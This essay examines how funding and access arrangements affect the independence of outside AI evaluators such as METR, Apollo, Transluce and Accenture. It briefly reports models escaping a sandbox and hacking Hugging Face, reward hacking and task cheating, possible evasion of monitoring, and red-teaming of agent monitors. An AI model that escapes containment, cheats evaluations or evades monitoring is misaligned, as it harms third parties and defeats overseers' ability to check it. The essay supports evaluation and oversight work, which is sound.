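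The foundation cut its financial tie to Philip Morris in 2023, when it received a final payment of $122.5 million and promised to take no more tobacco money. Its chief executive, Cliff Douglas, told Asian Trader (*Formerly Philip Morris backed foundation severs ties with nicotine industry*) that any skepticism about its independence could be "laid to rest." Adan and colleagues' test for AI evaluators is whether the funder can withdraw its support. That test would also suggest that the foundation had become freer, since Philip Morris could no longer threaten to stop paying.

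Health bodies were not persuaded. WHO repeated the refusal in its *Alert on Philip Morris-funded Foundation name change* (2024), after the foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. Expose Tobacco's *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it’s Shrinking* (2026), a brief from a campaign against the industry, reports that the charity received only $5,821 in new contributions in 2025 and still relies mainly on returns from Philip Morris's money. An endowment can protect an organization from future threats, but it can't make others trust one that the company created for its own reasons.

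Gilmore and colleagues argue that a company's product determines only how much harm a conflict of interest does, while the conflict itself comes from the wish for profit, which other industries share. By that reasoning, the tobacco industry's history is relevant to AI developers even though cigarettes kill people when used as intended and AI models mostly don't. But tobacco companies denied dangers they knew about, while several AI developers publish warnings about their own models. Scientists could also study smokers without any help from Philip Morris, whereas nobody outside a developer can test its unreleased model without its cooperation. The tobacco case is therefore a better argument for refusing a developer's money than for refusing to deal with the developer at all.

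### Company money in academic AI research

Universities took AI companies' money long before specialist evaluators existed. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla studied computer science professors at four leading North American universities. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They compare this with the tobacco industry's support for scientists, but they measured who had taken money, not whether it changed the professors' findings. AI research has no equivalent of Oostrom's matched drug trials, so the size of any bias is unknown.

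Returning industry money wouldn't remove every tie between researchers and AI companies. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America were going into industry by 2020, up from about 20% in 2004. A professor who has never taken a grant from Google may still have students who want to work there.

The most ambitious attempt to protect the independence of academics working with a technology company came in a set of studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Meta, which owns both, covered the costs but didn't pay the outside academics, who registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' content. In one experiment, researchers replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with posts in chronological order for three months. The users saw different content, but their political attitudes barely changed.

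The project invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, to observe. In a 2023 article in *Science*, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it shouldn't be a model for future work. Meta's staff handled the raw data. The academics couldn't ask for information they didn't know existed, and the company had little reason to tell them about it.

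In 2024, researchers led from the University of Massachusetts Amherst challenged the experiment, reporting, also in *Science*, that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election that reduced the amount of misinformation in ordinary feeds. The experiment may therefore have compared the chronological feed with an unusually good version of the algorithm, which the experimenters had not chosen.

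### When the critics depend on the company

New America, a think tank in Washington, had received more than $21 million from Google, its executive chairman Eric Schmidt and his family's foundation since 1999, according to *The New York Times*. It also housed Open Markets, a team of about ten people who argued that companies such as Google had become too powerful. In June 2017 the European Union fined Google €2.4 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results, and the team's leader, Barry Lynn, published a statement praising the decision. The *Times* reported that Schmidt expressed his displeasure to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, who soon told Lynn that his team had to leave.

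Slaughter denied that Google was behind the decision and said that Lynn had repeatedly failed to be open and cooperative with his colleagues. But she had also accused him in an email of "imperiling the institution as a whole." Google said it had not threatened to cut off its funding. These statements could all be true, because major donors don't need to threaten a think tank whose president knows who they are.

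People heard about Open Markets because the team already existed and Lynn was willing to talk to reporters. If New America had quietly decided not to hire another critic of Google, or an analyst had chosen a safer subject, there would have been no story.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies and often criticizes them, avoids this problem by refusing corporate money. The policy doesn't guarantee that AI Now is right, and its donors may have their own preferences. But if it says nothing about a Google product, readers can at least rule out Google's money as the reason.

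### Is it worse to fund critics than testers?

A tester usually has a defined task, which a second team can often repeat. A critic's most important decision is what to write about, and nobody can check an article the critic chose not to write. The usual safeguards don't help much with this. Bak-Coleman quotes METR's policy on conflicts of interest, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment." That is a good test for a report, but it doesn't apply when a critic writes nothing.

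A watchdog's silence about its funder is hard to detect by counting criticisms. Suppose a watchdog publishes 12 criticisms a year of four equally bad developers, one of which funds it. Each developer should get three on average, so a single criticism of the funder would look suspicious. But a watchdog that picked its targets at random would criticize any given developer once or not at all in about 16% of years. Real developers also aren't equally bad, so even several years of counts might prove little.

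On the other hand, a critic is easier to replace than an evaluator. Anyone can criticize a developer's safety policy, so if one watchdog goes quiet, another may notice the same flaw. An evaluator with early access to a model may be one of only two or three organizations that could find a problem before release, so a lenient evaluator can do more immediate damage than a timid critic. Funding critics becomes more dangerous when the same few companies fund most of them, because there may then be nobody left to speak up.

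Competitors sometimes fund criticism too. In 2016 the software company Oracle, which was fighting Google in court, confirmed that it had helped fund the Google Transparency Project, a campaign that investigated Google's influence. Such funding gives a critic no reason to stay silent about the target, and the critic's facts may be correct. But if every developer funded criticism of the others, the public would hear little about the faults all developers share.

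### What if nobody else will pay the critics?

The best argument for developers funding their critics is that there may otherwise be no critics at all. A watchdog needs less equipment than an evaluator, but its staff still need salaries. Open Markets did years of work on monopolies inside New America, a think tank that Google helped fund. If New America had refused such funding, it might never have had the money to house Open Markets. Suppose a developer funds ten critics and six go easy on it. The other four may still be more than would have existed without the funding, and the six can still criticize the developer's competitors.

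This is a reasonable argument when the alternative really is nothing, but it leaves out two problems. Readers may take the six critics' silence as a sign that the developer has done nothing wrong. A critic that hires more staff with a developer's money also becomes harder to run without that money, so it may become less independent as it grows. Open Markets survived its removal because it found other donors and became a separate institute. A critic with no other donors would have had a stronger reason to keep quiet.

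The risk also depends on how freely the watchdog can choose whom and what to scrutinize. SaferAI rates developers' safety frameworks against a common set of criteria, so people could notice if it left out a large developer or skipped a criterion. A developer could do less harm by funding regular work of this kind than by funding a group that decides each month whom to criticize. Even then, somebody has to choose the criteria, and a funder would have an interest in that choice.

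## What has happened when AI developers paid their evaluators?

Developers have paid outside evaluators for only a few years, mostly under confidential contracts, so there is far less evidence about these arrangements than about bond ratings or drug trials. The largest publicly announced agreement dates from September 2026, when Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture the first embedded evaluator of its models.

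### What Anthropic and Accenture agreed

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Its staff will red-team models, test safeguards and carry out alignment assessments, which look for signs that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. They will have access comparable to an employee's, which should let them observe a model during training, follow release decisions and question Anthropic's staff directly.

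Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) describes the companies as committing this money, but Anthropic wrote only that they "expect to invest" it in building capacity. The $2 billion is therefore not a fee, and Anthropic's half may not all go to Accenture. That half would average at least $200 million a year, about 24 times METR's 2025 budget.

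Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. Stanciuc reports that the company would prefer pooled or government money and is paying directly because neither source exists yet. That is a good reason to start with direct payment but a weaker one to continue it for five years. Anthropic's preference would be easier to believe if the company promised to hand the contract over to a pooled fund as soon as one existed.

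Accenture's own $1 billion makes it more dependent on developers, because it will have to earn that money back and only a handful of companies build models advanced enough to need this kind of evaluation. If Anthropic dropped Accenture after a harsh report, Accenture would have to sell its services to Anthropic's competitors, who would have seen the report too. But Accenture may also hope to sell evaluations to governments and insurers, which would have little use for a firm known to be lenient.

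### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic. Under an earlier agreement, Anthropic made its programming tool, Claude Code, available to tens of thousands of Accenture's developers, and the two companies launched a joint service to help other businesses adopt AI in software engineering. Stanciuc describes Accenture as the largest user of Claude Code. Accenture also offers its clients "a ready-made bench of Claude experts" and has launched a cybersecurity platform with Anthropic.

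Accenture uses Claude, earns money by installing it for others, and will help judge whether it is safe. If it reported that Claude was dangerous, some of its clients might cancel their projects. This conflict of interest would exist even if Accenture did the evaluation for free.

The US markets regulator, the SEC, bars financial auditors from having a direct business relationship with a company they audit, except as an ordinary customer. In 2004 an SEC judge barred Ernst & Young from taking on new publicly traded audit clients for six months because it had installed and jointly marketed PeopleSoft's business software while auditing PeopleSoft. Accenture's position looks similar to Ernst & Young's, though no such rule covers AI evaluators.

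Some points count in Accenture's favor. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even Anthropic's whole $200 million a year would be only about 0.3% of that. TechInformed reports that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI eight days before its deal with Anthropic, so it doesn't depend on Claude alone. Accenture's staff also use Claude every day, so a dangerous flaw could hurt the firm directly. In that respect it resembles a clothing brand that pays to have its suppliers inspected. But it is also partly a dealer, because it sells services built on Claude.

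In October 2026, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets the financial condition, although the team doing the evaluation may not. The operational condition is harder to judge, because tens of thousands of Accenture's developers have Anthropic's Claude Code. They could presumably switch to another company's tool, but that would take time and money.

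### OpenAI's rule that payment never depends on results

OpenAI offers to pay all of its outside assessors, and some decline, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). It pays in cash, credits for using its models, or both, and states that "no payment is ever contingent on the results."

Under this rule, an evaluator that finds a dangerous ability in one of OpenAI's models gets the same fee as one that finds nothing. New York's 2008 agreement on up-front fees was meant to do the same for bond ratings.

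But the rule covers only the current contract. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 per contract, and each contract has a 90% chance of leading to another. The evaluator can then expect nine more contracts. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 80%, and later renewals stay at 90%, the evaluator can expect only eight more (80% of the ten it could expect if renewed). The harsh report costs it $500,000 in expected income, as much as the fee that the rule protects.

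This could happen even if the developer honestly believed that the harsh evaluator was careless, or just preferred working with people who cause fewer problems. A longer contract would help, because an evaluator with three years of guaranteed work has less to fear from any one report, though it would still have to think about renewal in the third year.

The rule also leaves the developer free to decide whom to hire. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This fairly describes most paid work before a release, but "entirely" is an exaggeration because outsiders also test models after release without anyone selecting them.

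When a developer pays in credits, the size of the allowance can also change what an honest evaluator finds. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute in which performance improved by up to 59% when the testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and was still improving at the higher limit. A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by giving an evaluator too few credits. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report their budgets, which would at least let readers notice when a budget was small.

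Readers may have more trouble finding out how much an evaluator was paid. OpenAI has published contract excerpts that define the terms of the agreement as confidential information. An evaluator bound by that clause would need OpenAI's permission to disclose what OpenAI had paid it.

### How OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark

Secrecy about funding had already caused trouble for Epoch AI. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, many of which would take an expert hours or days. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its FrontierMath paper to thank OpenAI for its support, which earlier versions hadn't mentioned.

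In January 2025 a user of the online forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented the group from disclosing that role until around the time o3 was announced, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it could see most of the problems and their solutions. Its agreement not to train its models on them was only verbal.

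OpenAI's access made its score harder to trust even if it kept that promise. A company that can see a test can raise its score without training on the test, for example by choosing the model version that does best on it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said he personally believed the score, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own evaluation.

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of about 10%, far below the result of OpenAI's own test in December. Epoch AI published this score even though OpenAI had paid it, which is some evidence that it hadn't become lenient. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed.

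Epoch AI also changed its practices. It explained publicly what OpenAI owned and could see, and it kept the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI to check for an unfair advantage. In *Funders*, Epoch AI now commits to disclosing agreements that give companies access to its data. Before accepting a project, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes.

It still works for OpenAI. In 2026 its projects for the company included an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a set of open problems. Mathematicians haven't solved those problems, so no developer can see the solutions in advance, which avoids part of the earlier difficulty.

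FrontierMath measures mathematical skill, so OpenAI wanted a high score, whereas a developer would usually prefer a low score on a test of whether its model can help make a weapon. In this case secrecy seems to have done more harm than the money. Because the mathematicians didn't know about OpenAI's role, they couldn't choose whether to work on a project for it. Readers who saw the 25% score didn't know for weeks that OpenAI had seen most of the answers. Other developers' models were also scored on problems that belonged to a competitor. Epoch AI could have avoided most of this by refusing to keep OpenAI's role secret, even while taking its money.

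### What evaluators disclose about their fees

Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations, but it also lists paid and collaborative work for several developers. It evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025 and ran a small pilot for a new benchmark with Anthropic in 2024. The list may leave out projects worth less than $30,000. It gives dollar amounts for donations but not for this work, so readers can't tell whether Epoch AI could easily afford to lose a client like Google DeepMind.

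FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, promises in *We are committed to transparency* to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for for-profit developers, and to state in its publications which research was paid for this way. It also keeps the right to publish findings that don't reveal confidential information, and says it has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may delay publication to prevent harm, such as when a company hasn't yet fixed a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from its competitors.

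The total fraction still doesn't show how much an evaluator depends on any one developer. If developers supply 30% of its revenue, it might get 6% from each of five companies or all 30% from one. It could survive losing a client in the first case, but might have to lay people off in the second. Readers would learn more from the share that comes from the largest client, which an evaluator could publish without naming the client or disclosing the price of any contract.

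Apollo Research very likely earns fees from developers too. It reports that it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025, and OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor it works with. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) explained that market demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. This doesn't show which developers have paid Apollo or how much.

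Apollo is also setting up a team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. If it sells them to many ordinary businesses, it will depend less on developers. That could make its evaluations more trustworthy, as Mathis and colleagues' model of rating agencies implies. But if a developer used Apollo's software as a safeguard and then hired Apollo to test its safeguards, Apollo would be checking its own work, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron.

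### Are paid evaluations more lenient?

No published study shows whether AI evaluators are more lenient when developers pay them. The researchers who traced the funders of 519 evaluations did not test whether the source of the money changed the findings. The case for expecting leniency comes from bond ratings, pollution audits and drug trials, where researchers had something to compare the paid judgments with.

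Evaluators have enough discretion for leniency to matter. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, so this isn't an example of bias. But a paid evaluator with the same data would also have had to decide which successes to count, and a developer might care a lot which estimate the evaluator published.

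Comparing existing reports by paid and unpaid evaluators wouldn't settle whether payment affects their findings. SecureBio studies biological risks and Apollo studies deception, so a difference in how alarming their reports are could reflect their subjects. Developers may also choose to pay for evaluations of the models they are least worried about.

Anthropic's arrangements with METR and Accenture offer a better comparison, because both will have employee-like access but only Accenture has a paid relationship with Anthropic. If Anthropic asked both the same question about the same model, readers could see whether Accenture's conclusions were consistently milder. It would still be hard to tell whether payment was the reason. METR has years of experience testing advanced models, and many of its staff worry about catastrophic risks from AI, so the two might disagree even if neither were paid.

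### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing experiment would give many evaluation teams the same model, access, deadline, computing budget and fee, and randomly assign who pays the fee. If only some teams were paid, they could afford to work harder and might find more problems, which would hide any leniency.

The experimenters could also let the developer decide whether to rehire half the teams on each side, and have a neutral administrator decide for the other half. This would separate the effect of the developer's money from the effect of its power to choose, which the pollution experiment in Gujarat couldn't do. If only the power to choose mattered, developers could safely pay for evaluations as long as somebody else did the hiring.

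OpenAI recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed when comparing two models. But an experiment on whether payment makes evaluators lenient would have to let them choose the tasks and scoring, because leniency could affect those choices. A lenient evaluator might choose easy tests, give up early or describe a worrying result in mild language. If everyone had to run the same tests and score them the same way, paid and unpaid teams would probably get the same results even if payment does make evaluators lenient.

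The experimenters would also need to know the right answer, so they could train dangerous flaws into some models and count how many each team found and reported. Anthropic researchers did something similar in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had much less access to the model and its training data, failed. That experiment tested skill, since nobody's future income depended on the result. To test leniency, the experimenters would need the teams to believe they were doing ordinary commercial work, so the teams would have to agree in advance that some of their contracts might be tests. Readers who didn't know who had paid for each report could then judge how serious the report made the danger sound.

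The experiment would have to be large. If teams hired by a neutral body found 80% of the planted flaws and teams hired by the developer found 60%, the experimenters would need about 80 attempts in each group, or 160 in all, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is about as many as the outside evaluations cited in the 75 system cards researchers have surveyed. Planting several flaws in each model would reduce the number of evaluations needed, but not in proportion, because a team that misses one flaw is more likely to miss others.

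A cheaper alternative is to wait until a model is public and other people have found dangerous behavior that the early evaluators missed. Researchers could then check whether paid evaluators missed more of it than unpaid ones did. They would need to know who paid for each evaluation, what the evaluator had access to and how much time it had. Developers and evaluators could start publishing this information now.

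## Can an evaluator be independent if the developer controls its access?

METR doesn't take money from AI companies, so it can't lose a fee by publishing unfavorable findings. But it can't examine an unreleased model, or the company that built it, unless that company gives it access.

### What a developer can withhold

The developer decides which version of a model an evaluator sees. Evaluators have usually tested the final version, shortly before release. In 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether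 it monitors a model everywhere it uses it, and an evaluator can't learn about these procedures by testing the model.

The time and data an evaluator gets also matter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes two early cases of evaluators working inside a developer. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't run the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

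Evaluators also need to talk to staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots." Evaluators can request only documents they know exist, as the academics who worked with Meta on its election studies discovered.

After an evaluation, the developer may control what the evaluator can publish, and it decides whether to invite the evaluator back. An evaluator that specializes in the newest models would soon have little to offer without access to them, so losing the next invitation could hurt it as much as losing a client.

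### When OpenAI had to approve the report

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the finished model, a version with its safeguards removed, and the raw chain of thought, which is the text in which the model reasons before answering. METR tried to estimate how long a task the model could complete, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

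METR didn't consider either number robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. METR also found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported the model misbehaving during internal use, because a company that could catch these incidents could probably catch worse ones. But METR knew only about the incidents OpenAI had disclosed, and it acknowledged that this kind of evaluation could not establish whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring.

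OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's report before publication. According to METR, both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone, and METR didn't change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight."

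A developer's power to block reports makes them less informative even if it never uses that power. Suppose outsiders do ten evaluations and three find a serious problem. If the developer blocks two of those three, the public sees eight reports, and the share that describe a serious problem falls from 30% to 12.5%. Readers who can't tell whether this has happened should put less trust in every favorable report, including those about developers that block nothing.

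Anthropic had a similar power over METR's review of part of its August 2026 risk report, published in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. Both companies behaved well, but the terms still matter because a developer is most likely to use such a power when a report threatens to seriously damage it, and neither of these reports did.

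### METR's access inside Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it couldn't publish everything about its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, outsiders would examine the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees got workspace and company equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

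A few months earlier, in May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

Anthropic responded to this criticism by giving METR more access, which is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a developer bluntly and keep its access. But this is only one case. Anthropic's chief executive had named METR as an example when he promised in September to let outside evaluators in, so excluding it a month later would have been embarrassing. A less famous evaluator might not have had that protection.

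### A finding without most of the evidence

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic came out on November 5. The work began on August 12, two months before the October announcement, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

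METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version, which METR had read, was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. When METR did its own calculation from the private figures, one important indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two"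 would have been more informative than "less than two."

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold. An evaluator testing only the finished model could not have discovered this disagreement.

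This is the best evidence so far that METR can contradict a developer that controls its access. But Anthropic may not have minded the finding much. Its chief executive was already citing the acceleration as a reason for the industry to slow down. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and some investors might have been pleased to hear that its models were improving faster. A finding that Anthropic had concealed an accident would be a harder test of METR's independence.

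METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check whether METR interpreted it correctly, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

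Deeper access can make this problem worse. After a model's release, anyone can repeat many of the tests an evaluator ran on it. METR was free to publish the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public. An evaluator inside a company learns more, but most of what it learns is non-public, so the developer can redact more of the evidence.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why outsiders need to see an AI evaluator's evidence as well as its conclusions. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm. Evaluators therefore have to rely heavily on judgment, and outsiders need the evidence to disagree with them or develop better methods.

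Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, publishing that information could be too. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would make the same redactions and could give the same reason.

A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. On December 4, the company's head of UK and Ireland refused but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). The committee's chair replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but didn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence (Byrne, 2026). He asked for the report by December 11.

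Byrne's distinction is a good one. A second group of experts could read the unredacted evidence without publishing it and report whether they agreed with METR. This would roughly correspond to the repeat readings that kept Gujarat's pollution auditors honest, though Anthropic would still have to give the second group access.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026. All four will study whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't, but their tasks and terms differ.

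Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the methods OpenAI uses to align and control them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Their work includes checking whether training rewards such behavior and whether it has happened during internal use. If all six work full time, the project will take roughly 100 person-weeks, compared with about 28 for METR's assessment of Anthropic.

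Apollo will publish two reports under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

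METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run and will see versions of the model from different points in training. The two organizations have also tentatively agreed on a second assessment, in which METR would test OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions in unusual detail. Transluce can send only staff OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested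 and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish any results about such models. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The ban on publishing is a serious restriction because the Hugging Face attack involved internal models.

Goodfire, by contrast, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It will publish some findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an outside check.

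Transluce isn't accepting payment, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide equipment. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies either. Apollo and Goodfire are for-profit companies, and OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, so they may well be paid. But all four needed OpenAI's permission for access, whether or not they were paid.

### Is this the access OpenAI promised?

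In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. A worried employee, who could be the person an evaluator most needs to hear from, might therefore keep quiet.

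OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally. An informal remark may be wrong, which is a reason to require confirmation. But letting OpenAI correct the remark before publication would be enough, without also letting it keep the remark out of the report.

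Developers also have legitimate reasons to give an outsider less access than an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that people working on site may come across trade secrets by accident, and suggests supervising them, limiting what they can take away, and requiring cooling-off periods before they work elsewhere. But it recommends that developers grant evaluators' requests unless they have a specific reason to refuse, which they should share with the evaluators. Transluce's agreement leaves the decision to OpenAI.

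Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concludes that they don't fulfill Altman's promise, though they may fulfill the vaguer White House Accord. Both judgments seem right. A six-week review by people who can't read internal messages or publish findings about internal models is useful, but employees don't work under those conditions. OpenAI can still keep the promise if it treats these agreements as a first step.

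### What evaluators are asking for

An evaluator negotiating alone has little power, because the developer can turn to a less demanding one. Developers have less room to shop around if evaluators insist on the same minimum terms. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, may be most useful for setting those terms. It also gives evaluators a common format for disclosing their working conditions, and Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI.

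The forum went further on September 18, 2026, in an open letter on embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. It calls on developers to:

- use several evaluators that are meaningfully independent, have full editorial control and do no other significant business with the developer (a condition that Accenture, which sells services built on Claude, would struggle to meet);
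- give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees doing comparable work, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff;
- let evaluators speak directly to the company's board, and publish their findings after a time-limited redaction process that protects only a few critical interests;
- protect evaluators from retaliation over unflattering conclusions, including retaliatory lawsuits and the loss of their funding.

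By this measure, OpenAI's agreement with Transluce does well on contact with the board, because Transluce can raise concerns directly with the Safety and Security Committee. Apollo's restrictions on conversations fall short. Even the letter's narrower redaction right might have allowed Anthropic's redactions in November, because Anthropic could argue that they were justified on permitted grounds such as intellectual property and public safety.

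The letter calls for "funding mechanisms" that would make evaluators confident of keeping their funding after reporting bad news, but doesn't specify any. A contract could, for example, require a developer to pay the full amount even if it ended the work early. This would help a paid evaluator worried about covering salaries, at least until the contract ran out. It wouldn't help METR, which receives no fee but could still lose its access.

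Many of the signatories run or work for organizations that would like to be embedded, so they have an interest in these demands. The demands may still be reasonable, but that interest is a reason to look closely at the rules evaluators have written for themselves.

### Job offers, family ties and competitors' shares

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in the AEF-1 standard. One of the standard's questions is whether staff working on an evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month or is about to join it can truthfully answer no.

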